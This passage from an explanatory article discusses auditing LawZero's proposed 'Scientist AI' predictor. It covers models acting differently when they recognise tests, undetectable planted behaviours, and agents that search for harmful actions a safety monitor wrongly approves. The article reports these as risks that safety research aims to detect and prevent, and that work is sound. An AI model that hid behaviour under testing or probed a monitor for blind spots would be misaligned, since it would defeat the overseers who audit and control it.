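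A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the most advanced models already do this. He expects Scientist AI not to, because it would have no goal to protect, but auditors cannot assume this when they are testing whether it has goals. Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by asking the same questions as ordinary users, which is easier with a predictor than with an agent. For example, a query about next month's clinical trials looks the same whether it comes from an auditor or an investor.

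Computer scientists have also proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant some kinds of behaviour that no practical test of its answers would find. This result mainly concerns dishonest developers, whereas Bengio's argument is about goals that arise by accident. Outsiders checking a closed model face both risks, so they need some assurance about who trained it and how.

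### Objections to the design

Critics doubt that a system can learn causes without acting. For example, smokers may get ill more often because smoking harms them, or because some other factor leads people both to smoke and to fall ill, and records of who smoked may not show which explanation is right. Bengio replies that the predictor can learn from other people's experiments, and could help to choose new ones by estimating how much each would reveal. This works well where a good trial already exists. Elsewhere the predictor should give uncertain answers, which would be honest but might be less useful than those of a system that can experiment.

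Another objection is that most text contains claims, not established facts, so a predictor might learn to recognise truth in mathematics and physics but not in psychology. Bengio and colleagues reply that estimating the truth behind every claim gives the predictor practice in all subjects, and that a true explanation usually accounts for more of the evidence than a false one. They describe these as assumptions that still need testing. Bengio expects any failure to appear as low confidence, but a predictor could also learn to treat a popular opinion as fact and repeat it with high confidence. Auditors could catch this on questions with clear outcomes, but hardly on questions about people's private intentions.

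Critics also worry about feedback between generations of predictors. A predictor's answers influence the world, and the developer trains the next predictor on the data that result. Bengio and colleagues would allow this as long as the new data enter as ordinary observations and nobody rewards a predictor for having caused them. That removes the direct incentive to influence the data, but a company could still redesign its next predictor because customers disliked the last one's answers. The consequences of those answers would then influence training in a way that the code for any single training run would not show.

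### Using the predictor inside an agent

Even a predictor without goals can easily become part of a system that has them. Someone could ask it how likely each of 100 actions is to make a profit, carry out the most promising one and repeat. The whole system would then pursue profit, although the predictor only answered questions. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees do not prevent this, and they leave the safety of such agents to later work.

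LawZero nevertheless wants to use the predictor to check other companies' agents, by estimating how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the dangerous ones. Suppose the predictor wrongly approves 1 in 1,000 harmful actions. If an agent tries 1,000 different harmful actions and the errors are independent, it has about a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. An audit of randomly chosen actions would make the predictor look more reliable than it is, because an agent may search for actions that the predictor gets wrong.

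Bengio acknowledged this problem in the interview and called a completely adversarial contest "hopeless". In the longer term, he plans to train the agent and its safety check together as one network, and to keep the agent away from actions where the check is uncertain. He expects the same kind of mathematics to apply to that system, but the 2026 paper does not cover it.

### Is there a trained system to audit?

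LawZero has not announced a finished predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the work was under way and much remained to be done. The July paper specifies what the text-rewriting software must achieve but does not provide a completed algorithm. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still in development.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio described two kinds of experiment. LawZero would train small models from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion weights, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It would also adapt a larger existing model and measure whether that model became less deceptive as training continued. He expects the larger model to be more capable but to lack the mathematical guarantees.

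The comparisons may be hard to interpret. Bengio said that most of the open-weight models his team had tried lost performance on standard tests after even a little extra training on anything, probably because their developers had tuned them to those tests. So a lower score after LawZero's training would not necessarily mean the model had become less capable.

LawZero's small models would be good ones for outsiders to check. Bengio does not expect them to compete with leading systems, so LawZero would have little commercial reason to withhold their weights, training data or records. It could also train a few extra copies with a planted goal and see whether outside teams could identify them. If teams with full access to a small model failed, a team that could only query a large closed model would be unlikely to succeed.
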